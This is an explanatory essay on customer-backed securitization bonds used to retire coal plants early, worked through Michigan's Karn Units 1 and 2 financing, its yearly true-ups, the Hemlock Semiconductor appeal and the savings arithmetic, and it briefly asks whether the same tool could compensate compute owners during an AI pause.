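# Customer-backed bonds for closing coal plants early, and whether the same tool could pay for an AI pause

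## Why closing a coal plant early leaves customers with a bill

Utility securitization refinances a large cost that an electric utility has run up. Investors buy low-interest bonds, the utility gets its money back at once, and its customers repay the investors over many years through a separate charge on their bills. Several US states allow this for coal plants, so that closing a plant before customers have finished paying for it doesn't make their rates jump.

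The first question is whether customer-backed bonds really make coal plants close sooner and customers pay less. The second is whether the bonds could also work for idle AI hardware. An AI pause would temporarily halt the training of more capable AI models, leaving the owners of specialized chips and data centers ("compute") with expensive equipment and fewer uses for it. Compensating them could be one way to soften their opposition. The coal case has to come first because the bonds depend on an arrangement peculiar to electricity, in which state regulators have usually committed a utility's customers to paying for its plants whether or not they run.

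### How customers pay for a power plant

In most of the Southeast, the Midwest, the Plains and the West, one company owns the power plants and wires in its territory and sells electricity there without competition. In exchange for the monopoly, it accepts prices set by a state regulator, usually a public utility commission. This bargain, which lawyers call the regulatory compact, dates from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries (Eisenberg and Winston, *Securitization of Coal Plant Retirements*, 2022).

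Under "cost-of-service regulation", the commission works out what it costs to serve customers and sets rates to bring in that sum. *Harnessing Financial Tools to Transform the Electric Sector*, a report for the Sierra Club by Varadarajan, Posner and Fisher (2018), divides the sum into three parts. The first is fuel, wages and maintenance, which ratepayers (the customers who pay the regulated rates) cover at cost, with no profit for the utility. The second is depreciation, which pays back the original investment in installments over the plant's expected life. The third is a return on whatever part of the investment ratepayers have not yet paid back. The report compares the last two to a mortgage, with depreciation as the principal and the return as the interest.

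The rate base is the total investment on which the commission lets the utility earn a return. To be included, an investment generally has to be prudent and "used and useful" in providing service. *Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant, 2024) discusses both tests. The return is the utility's cost of capital, a blend of the returns that lenders and shareholders require. According to the Sierra Club report, in 2018 lenders got 3 to 6 percent, shareholders got 9 to 11 percent, and the blend was usually 7 to 9 percent.

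Suppose a hypothetical plant cost $100 million and has a 40-year life. Customers repay that cost in equal installments ("straight-line" depreciation), plus an 8 percent return. This example ignores income tax. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and customers pay running costs on top.

| Year | Unpaid at start | Depreciation | Return at 8% | Customers pay | Unpaid at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
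| 1 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 95.0 |
| 3 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 92.5 |
| 30 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 25.0 |

The last column shows the undepreciated balance, also called the unrecovered book value, which is the part of the plant's cost that customers have not yet paid back through rates. Over the full forty years, customers pay $264 million for the $100 million plant, and $164 million of that is return.

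The return is also a utility's main source of profit. Shareholders earn nothing on money spent on fuel, but they earn a return every year on money spent on equipment until customers have paid it off. Economists have worried since a 1962 paper by Averch and Johnson that this leads utilities to build too much, and it also gives utilities a reason to keep what they have built.

### How an old plant comes to carry a large balance

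The undepreciated balance reflects past spending, which closing the plant does not undo. Whether the plant is worth running for another year depends on whether its fuel, labor and upkeep cost less than getting the same electricity elsewhere. Coal plants began to become the more expensive option in the 2010s. *Utilities, Analysts, and Customers Agree*, published by RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, puts the fuel cost of gas-fired power at $35 to $55 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and $20 to $30 in 2021, against $20 to $25 for coal. The cost of new solar, after tax credits, fell from about $200 to the same $20 to $25. *How To Retire Early* (Bodnar, Gray and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 79 percent of US coal capacity cost more to keep running than new wind or solar with batteries would cost to build. RMI and the Sierra Club, which both want coal plants closed, helped produce that estimate,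 and it predates the surge in electricity demand from data centers. But utilities' own planning studies, including PacifiCorp's, gave similar results.

Unlike the invented plant in its thirtieth year, many real plants this old are far from paid off, mainly because their owners added pollution controls late in the plants' lives. Celebi, Graves and colleagues report in *Managing Coal Plant Retirements for an Orderly Transition to Decarbonization*, a briefing by the consulting firm Brattle, that utilities fitted such equipment to 77 gigawatts of regulated coal capacity between 2010 and 2019. About half of that capacity got selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, at an average of roughly $492 per kilowatt, or almost $250 million for a 500-megawatt unit. According to RMI's *Utility Transition Hub*, such upgrades more than doubled a typical coal plant's book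 value, all with regulators' approval.

The spending may have been reasonable at the time. Federal rules on mercury and on pollution that drifts across state lines forced owners to either invest heavily in their plants or close them early. The owners of many older plants chose closure, so the plants still open tend to be the ones whose owners invested.

Suppose the invented plant gets $55 million of controls at the end of year 30, when customers still owe $25 million, and the commission spreads the $80 million over another twenty years. The yearly payment rises from $4.7 million to $10.4 million, about what customers paid when the plant was new. If cheaper power becomes available and the utility wants to close the plant five years later, customers still owe $60 million on a 35-year-old plant. The extra twenty years are plausible, since RMI's *Securitization in Action* mentions upgraded plants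 that their owners could keep operating through the 2070s.

The often-repeated total of over $100 billion in coal assets on utilities' books in 2020 comes from the same article. RMI's earlier piece, which presumably covers a different set of plants, put coal and gas steam plants at $42 billion in 2005 and nearly $96 billion in mid-2021, while their capacity fell from 150 to 126 gigawatts. Coal plants also ran less, with output falling from 68 to 45 percent of capacity, so each unit of electricity carried a larger share of the debt.

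These totals are out of date, and no newer national figure for coal seems to have appeared. RMI's *Tracking the US Utility Transition with Data* covers years through 2024 but gives a figure only for power plants of all kinds, which make up less than a quarter of the value of utilities' grid assets. It is hard to guess even whether the coal balance has risen or fallen. Depreciation and closures shrink it every year, but closures have slowed and owners keep spending on their plants. EconoFact's *The Costs of Continuing Coal-Fired Power in the United States* (2026) attributes the slowdown to demand from data centers and to federal support for coal, including emergency orders that keep at least six plants open. In December 2026 Duke Energy's Indiana utility asked for a $431 million rate increase to cover coal plants and grid upgrades, as DiGangi reported in *Duke Indiana requests $431M rate hike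 for coal plants, grid upgrades* (2026).

### Who pays when the plant closes

Some coal plants belong to "merchant" generators, which have no captive customers and sell at market prices. When such a plant stops making money, its owner usually closes it and takes the loss on any investment it has not recovered, because running the plant would lose more. A regulated utility expects to recover its investment even if the plant closes early, so someone has to decide how to handle the unrecovered balance. Commissions have three traditional ways of doing this, and customer-backed bonds are a fourth.

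Leaving the balance in rates is the gentlest option for everyone in the short run. The plant closes, and the commission lets the utility keep collecting depreciation and a return on the balance, which accountants then call a regulatory asset because it exists only on paper. In the invented case, customers would make the same payments over fifteen years as if the plant had stayed open, starting with $8.8 million in the first year after closure. Shareholders lose nothing, but customers pay a profit on a plant that produces no electricity while also paying for its replacement, and some of them will have moved into the utility's territory long after the plant shut. Ron Binz, a former chair of Colorado's utility commission, told Canary Media that utilities would prefer this outcome, with customers paying off the old plant while the company earns returns on new ones. The utility still runs the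 risk that a later commission may stop the payments. Varadarajan and colleagues found that, because of this risk, utilities seldom ask for more than five to seven years.

Under accelerated depreciation, the utility collects the remaining installments before the plant shuts. If it sets the closing date five years ahead, it has to collect $12 million a year in depreciation instead of $4 million, which raises the first year's bill for the plant from $8.8 million to $16.8 million. Customers pay less in total, $74.4 million instead of $98.4 million, because the utility earns its return for five years rather than fifteen.

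An increase like that can exceed the savings from cheaper power. The Sierra Club report works through a representative plant with $433 million outstanding and twenty years to go. Its electricity costs $55 per megawatt-hour: $34 for running the plant, $9 for depreciation and $12 for the return. Buying wind power under contract would replace the $34 with $20. But paying off the plant in five years raises depreciation from $9 to $36, so the first-year cost is $68. By the sixth year customers would pay only for the wind power, but the commissioners who have to approve the increase may not feel able to wait that long. The utility loses too. In the same example, the present value of its future earnings (what they are worth today) falls from $3.30 to $1.45 per megawatt-hour, because a contract for someone else's wind power adds nothing to the rate base.

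The commission can also refuse to let the utility collect some or all of the balance, which is called a disallowance. If it disallowed half of the $60 million, shareholders would write off $30 million and the customers' first-year payment would drop to $4.4 million. A decent argument for disallowance is that shareholders earn several percentage points more than lenders because they are supposed to bear risk, including the risk that a plant loses its market. *Privatizing the Risks and Not Just the Profits* (2021), a reply to *How To Retire Early* by the Colorado group Clean Energy Action, makes this complaint in its title. One argument against disallowance is the compact, since the commission approved the investment. Another is that the utility still owes its own lenders and has less income to pay them, so its credit rating may suffer and customers may pay more for the next project. And a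 company that expects to lose money on every early closure will fight them all. This last objection seems the strongest if the aim is to get plants shut, though it is no reason to spare a utility that spent imprudently.

When the plant closes, bond investors pay the utility the whole $60 million balance. Customers still repay the investors in full, through a charge that state law protects, but at a much lower interest rate than the utility's cost of capital. Shareholders give up the return they would have kept earning.

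In practice, shareholders seem to have borne little of the cost. Celebi and colleagues list retired coal plants in twenty states where utilities won approval to recover more than $5 billion over about a decade, through regulatory assets, faster depreciation and, in some cases, bonds. The list covers only what utilities recovered, so it doesn't show how much commissions refused, but RMI also reads the precedents as leaving customers with most of the bill.

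Faced with these choices, a commission can let the plant run. Gowrisankaran and colleagues calculate that regulated states lost 17.2 percent of their coal capacity between 2006 and 2018, while states with competitive generation lost 26.0 percent. The two groups differ in other ways, so this gap is weak evidence of the effect of regulation. The researchers' model of utility behavior provides better evidence: a company that only minimized costs would retire 71 percent more coal capacity than a regulated utility within thirty years of a sudden fall in gas prices. Part of the reason is the "used and useful" test, which gives a utility an incentive to run an expensive plant just to keep it in the rate base. Consistent with this, a study of the Midwest by the consultancy Grid Strategies, cited in Floodlight's *Coal was on its way out*, found that 14 percent of coal plant starts by regulated utilities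 lost money in 2023, against 2 percent for merchant plants.

### Where the bonds came from

Customer-backed bonds predate their use for closing coal plants. In the 1990s and early 2000s, when gas was cheap and new gas turbines were efficient, about twenty states opened power generation to competition. Utilities there had to part with their plants, often at prices below the undepreciated balance, and could no longer recover the difference, called "stranded cost", through ordinary rates. Legislatures let them recover it by selling bonds that customers would repay. By 2020, utilities had issued some $50 billion of these bonds over two decades, according to *Comparing 2019 Securitization Legislation in Colorado, Montana, and New Mexico* (Lehr and O'Boyle, 2020). The first bonds compensated owners for value that a change in the law had destroyed, rather than paying them to close plants. In that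 respect, they are a closer precedent for an AI pause than the coal bonds are.

Investors got used to the bonds, and utilities began using them for other costs, notably hurricane damage and wildfire claims. Utilities later used them for coal plants, at first under laws written for other purposes. Michigan's law dated from 2000, and Wisconsin had one for the cost of pollution controls, which Eisenberg and Winston credit with helping to retire the Pleasant Prairie plant in 2018. Colorado, Montana and New Mexico passed laws covering early plant closures in 2019. Kansas, Missouri, Indiana and North Carolina followed in 2021, though Indiana's law was a pilot for one plant and North Carolina's covers only half of the remaining balance. The list of uses is still growing. In October 2026, Virginia's regulator let Dominion Energy use the same method to spread a year's unrecovered fuel costs over seven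 years. IEEFA's *Dominion fuel cost securitizations obscure the real cost of gas generation* (2026) criticizes this for hiding what gas-fired power costs.

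## How a charge on electricity bills becomes a top-rated bond

In December 2023 Consumers Energy, one of Michigan's two large electric utilities, arranged the sale of $646 million in bonds to pay off Karn Units 1 and 2, two coal units it had agreed to retire that year. The investors got no claim on the plant, and their repayment has to come from a charge on electricity bills. Neither the utility nor the State of Michigan guarantees repayment, according to Consumers Energy's *Form 8-K* (2023), the securities filing that contains the prospectus.

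Such bonds nevertheless tend to carry a triple-A rating, the highest grade, as the financial adviser Fichera (2021) told a society of bond analysts. Citigroup, which advised on the Karn sale, planned it with that grade in mind. An ordinary utility bond is only as safe as the utility, but the Karn bonds depend on whether people in Consumers Energy's territory keep buying electricity, which is a fairly safe bet, and on whether Michigan keeps making them pay the charge. Most of the legal provisions are meant to ensure that the state does.

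### Getting a financing order

A Michigan utility that wants to sell such bonds applies to the state's utility commission under the Michigan Legislature's *Financing order; recovery of qualified costs*, part of a law from 2000. The commission has ninety days to issue or refuse a financing order, which irrevocably authorizes the bonds and the securitization charge. Customers pay this charge as a separate amount per kilowatt-hour until the bondholders are repaid.

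Consumers Energy applied on September 18, 2020, asking for up to $702.8 million. In a settlement the year before, it had promised to close the two units in 2023 and to seek bonds for the unpaid balance. The state's Attorney General, a consumer group, environmental groups and some large industrial customers joined the case. All the witnesses testified in writing and nobody cross-examined them. The commission ruled on December 17, the last day the law allowed.

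The commission first had to decide whether the balance qualified. The law covers costs that a utility "would be unlikely to collect in a competitive market", and the commission agreed that the cost of a closed coal unit fits that description. It then had to find that customers would pay less, in present value, than under ordinary financing. It estimated the saving at about $124 million, using an interest rate forecast made three years before the bond sale. The bonds also had to bring customers a "tangible and quantifiable" benefit and be likely to carry the lowest charge that market conditions allowed. The commission must approve any application that meets all the tests.

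The Michigan Public Service Commission's financing order, *In the matter of the application of Consumers Energy Company* (2020), allowed up to $688.3 million in bonds, of which $677.7 million was for the undepreciated balance and $10.6 million for the cost of issuing the bonds. The commission cut $1 million in fees that it considered excessive. It also left out $13.5 million that the utility planned to spend on the units before closing them, because it was deciding some of the same spending in a separate rate case and wanted to avoid confusion about which amounts the bonds would cover. The Attorney General's witness had made a different argument, that repairs to a plant with less than three years to run are running costs rather than investments.

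Only the utility may ask the commission to reconsider a financing order. Other parties have thirty days to appeal to the Michigan Court of Appeals, which may consider only whether the order is lawful and within the commission's powers. The Consumers Energy order let the utility decide whether and when to sell the bonds, within four and a half years of the order becoming final. This gave it time to fight any appeal and wait for a favorable market.

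### Turning future bills into cash

At this stage the utility has permission to charge its customers, for up to eight years, for a plant that no longer runs. This permission is hard to sell because the customers have not yet used the electricity or been billed for it, and lenders are wary of income that doesn't exist yet. The Michigan Legislature's *Securitization property; rights and interests* (2000) solves this by declaring the right to the charge a "present property right", even though collecting the money depends on things people have yet to do. The property includes all the money the charge brings in and the right to have the charge adjusted. The utility can now sell this property like any other asset.

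The buyer is a company that the utility sets up for the purpose. This special-purpose issuer, Consumers 2023 Securitization Funding LLC, exists to own the right to the charge and issue the bonds. The cash then moves in a loop:

1. Investors pay the issuer for the bonds. After fees and other initial costs, about $638.7 million was left.
2. The issuer pays this money to Consumers Energy for the right to the charge.
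3. The issuer pledges the right to a trustee, the Bank of New York Mellon, which acts for the bondholders.
4. Consumers Energy uses the money to retire its own debt and equity.

Without the last step, customers could end up paying twice. They were paying a return on the money lenders and shareholders had put into Karn. If the utility kept that capital and invested it elsewhere, customers would pay a return on it there while also repaying the bondholders. The law therefore allows the utility to use the proceeds only to retire debt and equity. Consumers Energy told the commission that it expected to pay down mortgage debt and send cash to its parent, CMS Energy, to reduce equity, in roughly the proportions in which it had raised its capital. The proportions matter because equity costs customers more than debt, and retiring only debt would leave the utility with a larger share of equity. The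 Attorney General wanted the order to fix an exact split, but the commission settled for the utility's commitment and regular reports.

The units also leave the rate base. Rates change only when the commission decides a new rate case, so until then customers get a bill credit for the Karn costs still in the old rates. The credit and the new charge start at the same time.

Consumers Energy continues to bill customers. As "servicer", it collects the charge, passes the money to the trustee and calculates the periodic adjustments, for an annual fee of 0.05 percent of the original bond amount, or $323,000. Consumers Energy's *Monthly Servicer's Certificate* (2026) for May 2026 records that the utility passed $8.6 million to the trustee that month. The trustee pays the bondholders twice a year. If a customer pays only part of a bill, the utility must split the payment proportionally between the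 bond charge and the rest of the bill, so it can't cover its own charges first.

### What the bondholders don't have to worry about

The most obvious danger is that the utility goes bankrupt. If Consumers Energy had borrowed against the charge, a bankruptcy court could delay the payments while it dealt with all the company's creditors, and the bonds would be little safer than the utility's other debt. The utility therefore sells the issuer outright ownership of the right to the charge, in what lawyers call a "true sale", so the utility's creditors have no claim on it.

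The sale looks a lot like a loan. The utility owns the buyer, keeps collecting the money, and shows the bonds as borrowing in its consolidated accounts. For federal income tax, the issuer's own lawyers treat the bonds as Consumers Energy's debt. A judge might reasonably question whether anything had been sold. But under the Michigan Legislature's *Agreement to transfer securitization property as true sale* (2000), the transfer is a sale if the contract expressly calls it one, whatever role the seller keeps. Under the legislature's *Financing order; effect in connection with bankruptcy* (2000), the financing order stays in force if the utility fails. If the utility stops handing over the money, the legislature's *Lien and security interest; creation; changes in order or charges attachment* requires the commission or a court to order payment when the bondholders' side applies.

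Some risk remains because federal law governs bankruptcy, and a state can't dictate every outcome. Consumers Energy warns investors that a court might treat the sale as a loan or combine the issuer's assets with the utility's. The charge might also be hard to separate from other money in the utility's accounts. Replacing the utility as collector would be difficult too. The order allows a new servicer to charge up to 0.75 percent a year, or $4.8 million, which customers would pay.

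New commissioners can't reduce the charge, even if they think the old ones were too generous, because the order that created it is irrevocable. A balance left in ordinary rates doesn't have that protection. If commissioners could reduce the charge, investors would presumably want a return closer to the one the utility's shareholders get. By law, bonds already sold also remain binding if a court later throws out the order.

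Irrevocability restrains the commission, but the legislature could repeal the whole law, so bondholders also get a state pledge. In the legislature's *Securitization bonds; state pledge of certain conduct* (2000), Michigan promises not to "take or permit any action that would impair" the value of the property, or to reduce the charge, until the bondholders have all their money. The bonds are not state debt, and the state doesn't promise to pay anything itself. By the late 2020s, Karn's customers will be paying for units that closed years earlier, and a legislature might be tempted to give them relief at the bondholders' expense. The pledge would allow bondholders to go to court and argue that the state had broken a contract.

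This protection probably depends more than the others on how courts would rule. Michigan's voters can pass laws by initiative, and the prospectus says only that constitutional protections "should apply" to those laws too. The pledge also does not bind Congress. Consumers Energy has agreed to fight a harmful change in the law, but neither it nor the issuer will compensate investors if it loses.

Customers might also try to escape the charge. Some of Consumers Energy's customers buy their power from another supplier and use the utility only for delivery, an arrangement that Michigan calls retail open access or "choice". If switching suppliers got rid of the charge, those who stayed would have to pay more, which would give them a reason to switch as well. So the charge is nonbypassable. Under the legislature's *Definitions*, customers owe it "regardless of the identity of the customer's electric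 generation supplier". There are three exceptions in the Karn order:

- Customers who already bought from another supplier on December 17, 2020, the date of the order, don't pay for as long as they stay with that arrangement. If they come back to the utility, they start paying, and they keep paying if they leave again.
- Customers don't pay on "self-service power", which is broadly electricity that they generate and use on their own site.
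- Companies that use the utility's wires to carry power from one of their industrial sites to an affiliate are also exempt.

Anyone who switched supplier after that date still had to pay the charge. The exemption for customers who had already switched doesn't reduce what bondholders receive, because the utility never counted on revenue from those customers. Self-supply leaves a slightly bigger gap in collections. The charge depends on how many kilowatt-hours a customer buys, so a household that installs rooftop solar panels can legally pay less.

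### The yearly recalculation

The utility has to set the charge in advance from a sales forecast, and the forecast will be wrong. A mild summer, a recession or a run of unpaid bills could leave the trustee short. If the charge were fixed, the bondholders would bear the loss. Michigan law therefore requires a true-up at least once a year, which corrects for past errors and resets the charge to a level that should cover the next year's payments. The utility can request additional true-ups if it expects a shortfall. Under the Karn order, anyone who contests an adjustment may challenge only the arithmetic.

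In July 2025 Consumers Energy applied for a new charge to run from October 2025 to September 2026. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *In the matter of the application of Consumers Energy Company* (2025), which has the same title as the financing order, sets out the calculation. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Needed for the coming year: principal 89.8, interest 25.4, fees 0.7 | 115.9 |
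| Less: collected in the closing year | −124.7 |
| Plus: costs of the closing year: principal 84.7, interest 30.2, fees 0.7, addition to cash balance 5.3 | +120.9 |
| To collect in the coming year | 112.1 |

Customers had paid $124.7 million over the year, about $9.1 million more than the $115.5 million cost of the bonds and fees. The utility kept $5.3 million of that excess to maintain a reasonable cash balance, because the money comes in monthly and unevenly while the large payments fall twice a year. The remaining $3.8 million reduced what customers had to pay next. The figures for the last three months of that year were still forecasts when the utility applied, and the next true-up would correct any errors.

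The commission then divided the $112.1 million among classes of customers, using the same formula it uses for the cost of generating capacity. Residential customers had to cover 45.7 percent, or $51.3 million. The utility expected to sell them 12.66 billion kilowatt-hours, so the charge was set at 0.4049 cents per kilowatt-hour, down from 0.4556 cents. For a household using 658 kilowatt-hours a month, the average in the financing case, the monthly charge fell from $3.00 to $2.66, a saving of about $4 over the year.

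Most of that fall would have happened without the refund. In its application, Consumers Energy (2025) estimated that the old charges would have brought in about $130 million from all customers over the coming year, far more than it needed.

These sums are small for a power bill. In March 2026 the Michigan Public Service Commission approved a general rate increase that added $6.46 a month for a household using 500 kilowatt-hours, according to its *Commission approves additional reliability investments* (2026). The same household was paying about $2 for Karn.

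The check on the arithmetic is narrow but real. Consumers Energy used the wrong percentages for energy lost on the wires in the first version of its 2025 application, and had to refile with slightly different charges for some large customers. The commission approved the corrected figures on September 11, about six weeks after the original filing. The charge has presumably changed since, because another yearly adjustment was due in 2026.

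### A customer that tried to get out

Hemlock Semiconductor, which makes the very pure silicon used in chips and solar panels, is Consumers Energy's largest single-site customer. To keep large industrial users in the state, Michigan passed a law in 2018 that lets a utility offer them a long-term rate based on the costs of a single power plant. Hemlock negotiated such a contract for twenty years from January 2021, with the price tied to the utility's Zeeland plant. Hemlock then learned that the utility also planned to bill it about $42 million over eight years for Karn.

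Hemlock had a stronger complaint than the usual objection to paying for a closed plant, because its new rate contained no Karn costs. Other customers had been paying for Karn in their ordinary rates, so they would get a credit when the new charge began. Hemlock would get the charge without the credit. It estimated that the bonds would leave it $28 million worse off in present value while everyone else gained $154 million. It argued that the law's promised benefit to customers couldn't mean making one customer pay for the others' gains. It also pointed out that the commission had already excused the choice customers, so "nonbypassable" didn't mean that everybody paid.

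The commission answered that the law requires a benefit to customers "collectively as a whole", and ordered Hemlock to pay. Hemlock appealed, and in November 2021 the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the commission in *In re Application of Consumers Energy Company for a Financing Order* (available on FindLaw).

The court relied mainly on the wording of the 2018 law and the contract. The law ties the special rate to a chosen plant but also allows "other terms and conditions", and Hemlock's contract required it to pay "applicable surcharges" associated with its electric service. Hemlock argued that a closed plant doesn't serve anybody. The court preferred the testimony of a commission staff witness, who said Zeeland was used only to calculate the price. Hemlock's electricity still came from the utility's whole system, and the leftover cost of retired plants is part of the general cost of running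 that system. Choice customers were different because they bought their power from other suppliers.

Hemlock also warned that this reading would let the utility move any cost it liked into surcharges and make the special rate meaningless. The court answered that the commission would have to approve any further charge and that only this one was before it. It added that Hemlock hadn't shown how a mistake about the contract would fall within the narrow review the law allows.

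The ruling seems sound as a reading of the contract, under which Hemlock was already paying a similar charge for coal units that closed earlier. Whether it is fair is less clear. The staff witness thought there were good arguments on both sides, and the commission refused the credit precisely because Hemlock's rate didn't include Karn.

The bondholders had little at stake in this dispute over which customers should pay. Hemlock argued that excusing it from the charge would not endanger the bonds, and it was probably right, because the true-up would have collected Hemlock's share from the other customers. For the year from October 2025, Hemlock's rate class had to contribute $5.3 million, or 4.7 percent of the total.

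### When sales shrink

The charge per kilowatt-hour also rises if customers use less electricity, because the utility divides the same amount due to bondholders by fewer kilowatt-hours. If the 2025 forecast of residential sales had been 10 percent lower, the charge would have been 0.450 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.405, and a household that still used 658 kilowatt-hours a month would have paid $2.96 rather than $2.66. If the forecast had been half as large, the household would have paid $5.33.

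Customers therefore carry the credit risk that lenders normally carry. They also cover each other's unpaid bills, because the utility sets the charge on the assumption that 1 percent of what it bills will never be paid. Actual losses have been lower, at 0.34 percent of billed revenue in the certificate for May 2026. When sales to one class of customers drop, the burden falls first on that class. Some of it can move to other classes when the commission updates its formula for dividing costs in later rate cases.

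Raising the charge works only while customers can't easily avoid it and don't much mind paying it. If it became large enough, each increase would push more people to cut their use or generate their own power, and eventually a higher charge would bring in less money. Citigroup's witness told the commission that the total of such charges had to stay below the level "likely to result in stress". The Karn charge began at about 3.5 percent of a typical household's bill, or 4.0 percent including the charge for an earlier set of bonds. Even if sales halved, the increase in the charge would add only a few percent to the bill.

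The bonds are also safer because they don't depend much on any single customer. If Hemlock closed its factory and the commission spread Hemlock's $5.3 million over everyone else in proportion to what they already pay, their charges would rise by about 5 percent. The household using 658 kilowatt-hours would pay 13 cents more a month.

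## Where the saving comes from and what shrinks it

Customer-backed bonds change the interest rate customers pay on the remaining balance of a closed coal plant and sometimes how long they take to repay it. A lower rate saves them money by almost any measure. A longer schedule lowers the monthly bill but adds interest, so whether customers gain depends on how much they value paying later.

### The arithmetic on $100 million

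Under ordinary rates, customers pay this much each year:

depreciation + (pre-tax cost of capital × balance unpaid at the start of the year)

Bonds like Karn's instead have roughly level payments, as a home mortgage does:

yearly payment = P × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

Here P is the amount borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years.

Michigan law requires the present value of the bond charges to be lower than that of payments under "conventional financing methods". Present value gives less weight to a payment the later it falls due. At a yearly discount rate d, a payment due in t years is worth that payment ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ today. The test doesn't specify a discount rate, so Consumers Energy used its own pre-tax cost of capital, 7.4 percent.

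The table applies this to $100 million repaid over eight years, with payments at the end of each year and no fees. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Ordinary rates | Bonds at 1.776% | Bonds at 5.3% | Value today of $1 paid that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.90 | 13.52 | 15.66 | 0.931 |
| 2 | 18.98 | 13.52 | 15.66 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 18.05 | 13.52 | 15.66 | 0.807 |
| 4 | 17.13 | 13.52 | 15.66 | 0.752 |
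| 5 | 16.20 | 13.52 | 15.66 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 15.28 | 13.52 | 15.66 | 0.652 |
| 7 | 14.35 | 13.52 | 15.66 | 0.607 |
| 8 | 13.43 | 13.52 | 15.66 | 0.565 |
| Total paid | 133.3 | 108.2 | 125.3 | |
| Present value | 100.0 | 79.5 | 92.1 | |

Each present value is the sum of the payments, each multiplied by the figure in the last column. Ordinary recovery comes to exactly 100 because the utility's return and the discount rate are both 7.4 percent. Customers pay 7.4 percent for each year of delay, which is assumed to be worth 7.4 percent to them. At this discount rate, any bond that costs less than 7.4 percent passes the test before fees.

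The first-year bill falls further than the present value of customers' payments does. At 1.776 percent interest, the bill drops from $19.9 million to $13.5 million, but $2.9 million of that drop comes from making the payments equal each year. At 5.3 percent, customers pay less than they would under ordinary rates for five years, then more for three.

### The forecast for Karn

The Michigan Public Service Commission's order (2020) sets out Consumers Energy's calculation for Karn. The utility expected customers to owe $691.2 million when the units closed, so ordinary recovery had that present value. The bonds would total $702.8 million to cover an additional $11.6 million in upfront costs. At an expected interest rate of 1.776 percent, the present value of the bond charges came to $565.2 million, which left a saving of $126 million. The commission put the saving at $124 million after making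 cuts to the application. The utility also calculated that the bonds would save money at any interest rate below 6.829 percent. This break-even rate is lower than 7.4 percent because the saving has to cover the fees first.

The Attorney General's consultant complained that he couldn't check the yearly charges behind these figures. The utility had refused to hand over Citigroup's cash-flow model, calling it complex and proprietary, and the ninety-day timetable left no time to compel its release. The utility answered that its exhibits contained enough information to reproduce the figures. It seems to have been right about the totals, since the formulas above, with $750,000 a year added for running costs, give a present value of $563 million and a break-even rate of 6.8 percent.

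### Borrowing without shareholders

Hemlock Semiconductor, which was fighting the charge, argued that the utility had compared the bonds with its most expensive way of raising money. Hemlock's consultant proposed paying off Karn with ordinary utility debt at 3.15 percent, plus about $55 million that the utility was holding for taxes not yet due. He estimated that this plan would cost $563.0 million in present value, $2.2 million less than the bonds.

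The utility replied that it was already using the tax money to hold down the cost of its other investments, so moving it to Karn would help nobody. It also said that if any newly invented plan counted as conventional financing, opponents could always devise one that cost less than the bonds. The first reply is convincing. Without the tax money, repaying $100 million of ordinary debt at 3.15 percent has a present value of $84.3 million, compared with $79.5 million for the bonds.

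At Hemlock's interest rate, the saving is $20.5 million on each $100 million. About $15.7 million of that comes from borrowing the whole sum instead of raising part of it from shareholders, and about $4.8 million comes from the bonds being cheaper than the utility's other debt. Part of the $15.7 million is income tax on shareholders' profits, which customers would otherwise have to cover.

A utility can't easily get the larger part of the saving by itself. Its ordinary lenders rely on shareholders to absorb losses first, and several hundred million dollars of extra debt would weaken its credit. With customer-backed bonds, the irrevocable charge protects lenders instead. The $126 million includes no deduction for the risks customers take on as a result, or for losing the chance that a later commission would cut the balance, so it probably overstates how much better off customers would have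 been.

### What higher interest rates left

Hemlock's consultant also warned that rates could be considerably higher by the time of the sale, more than two years away, and they were. Consumers Energy's 2025 true-up filing implies a rate of 5.55 percent on the shorter-dated bonds, because each repayment of principal cuts the next half-year's interest by 2.775 percent of the amount repaid. The average for the whole $646 million was probably about 5.3 percent, if payments in 2024 ran at the same pace as the later ones.

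At 5.3 percent over eight years, the charges have a present value of about $599 million, including running costs. The utility received $638.7 million for the Karn balance, so the estimated saving is about $40 million. The same bonds at 1.776 percent would have saved about $121 million. By this estimate, the rise in interest rates cut the saving by two-thirds, although the bonds still cost about 1.5 percentage points less than the break-even rate.

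The actual saving may be smaller. Customers are paying about $115 million a year in principal and interest, whereas an eight-year schedule would need only $101 million. At this pace they will repay the debt in 2030, less than seven years after the sale. Because they benefit from the low-interest borrowing for less time, the estimated saving falls to roughly $30 million.

Both estimates keep the 7.4 percent cost of capital from the 2020 case. But higher interest rates eventually raise the cost of ordinary financing as well as the cost of the bonds, and customers' savings depend on the gap between the two. With a cost of capital of 8 percent, the eight-year estimate would be about $53 million.

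### Eight years or fourteen

In 2020 the Attorney General and a group of large industrial customers wanted the bonds to run for 14 years rather than eight. The utility had chosen 14 years for its previous coal bonds, and it expected to pay 2.175 percent interest on new 14-year bonds. By the utility's own method, the longer bonds would save $182.5 million instead of $126 million. The yearly charge would be 38 percent lower, and customers would pay $187 million less over the first five years.

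Consumers Energy answered that customers would pay $62.2 million more in interest. It had originally planned to run the units until 2031, when its proposed charge would also end. With 14-year bonds, people who moved into its territory in the 2030s would pay for units that had closed long before they arrived. The Attorney General replied that if the aim were to minimize interest, the utility should propose one-year bonds.

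The utility preferred the shorter term because longer bonds would keep its debt higher for longer, since the rating agency Moody's counts such bonds as part of that debt. The utility's finance director testified that the longer term "would certainly not benefit the Company". The Attorney General emphasized this testimony because the law is concerned with benefits to customers.

The commission allowed a term of up to eight years. The discount rate largely determines whether that was the better choice for customers. The next table uses the 2020 forecasts to show the saving, in millions of dollars, on each $100 million compared with eight years of ordinary rates.

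| Discount rate | 8-year bonds at 1.776% | 14-year bonds at 2.175% | Effect of the longer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 20.5 | 28.6 | +8.1 |
| 3% | 23.1 | 23.5 | +0.4 |
| 0% | 25.1 | 16.2 | −8.9 |

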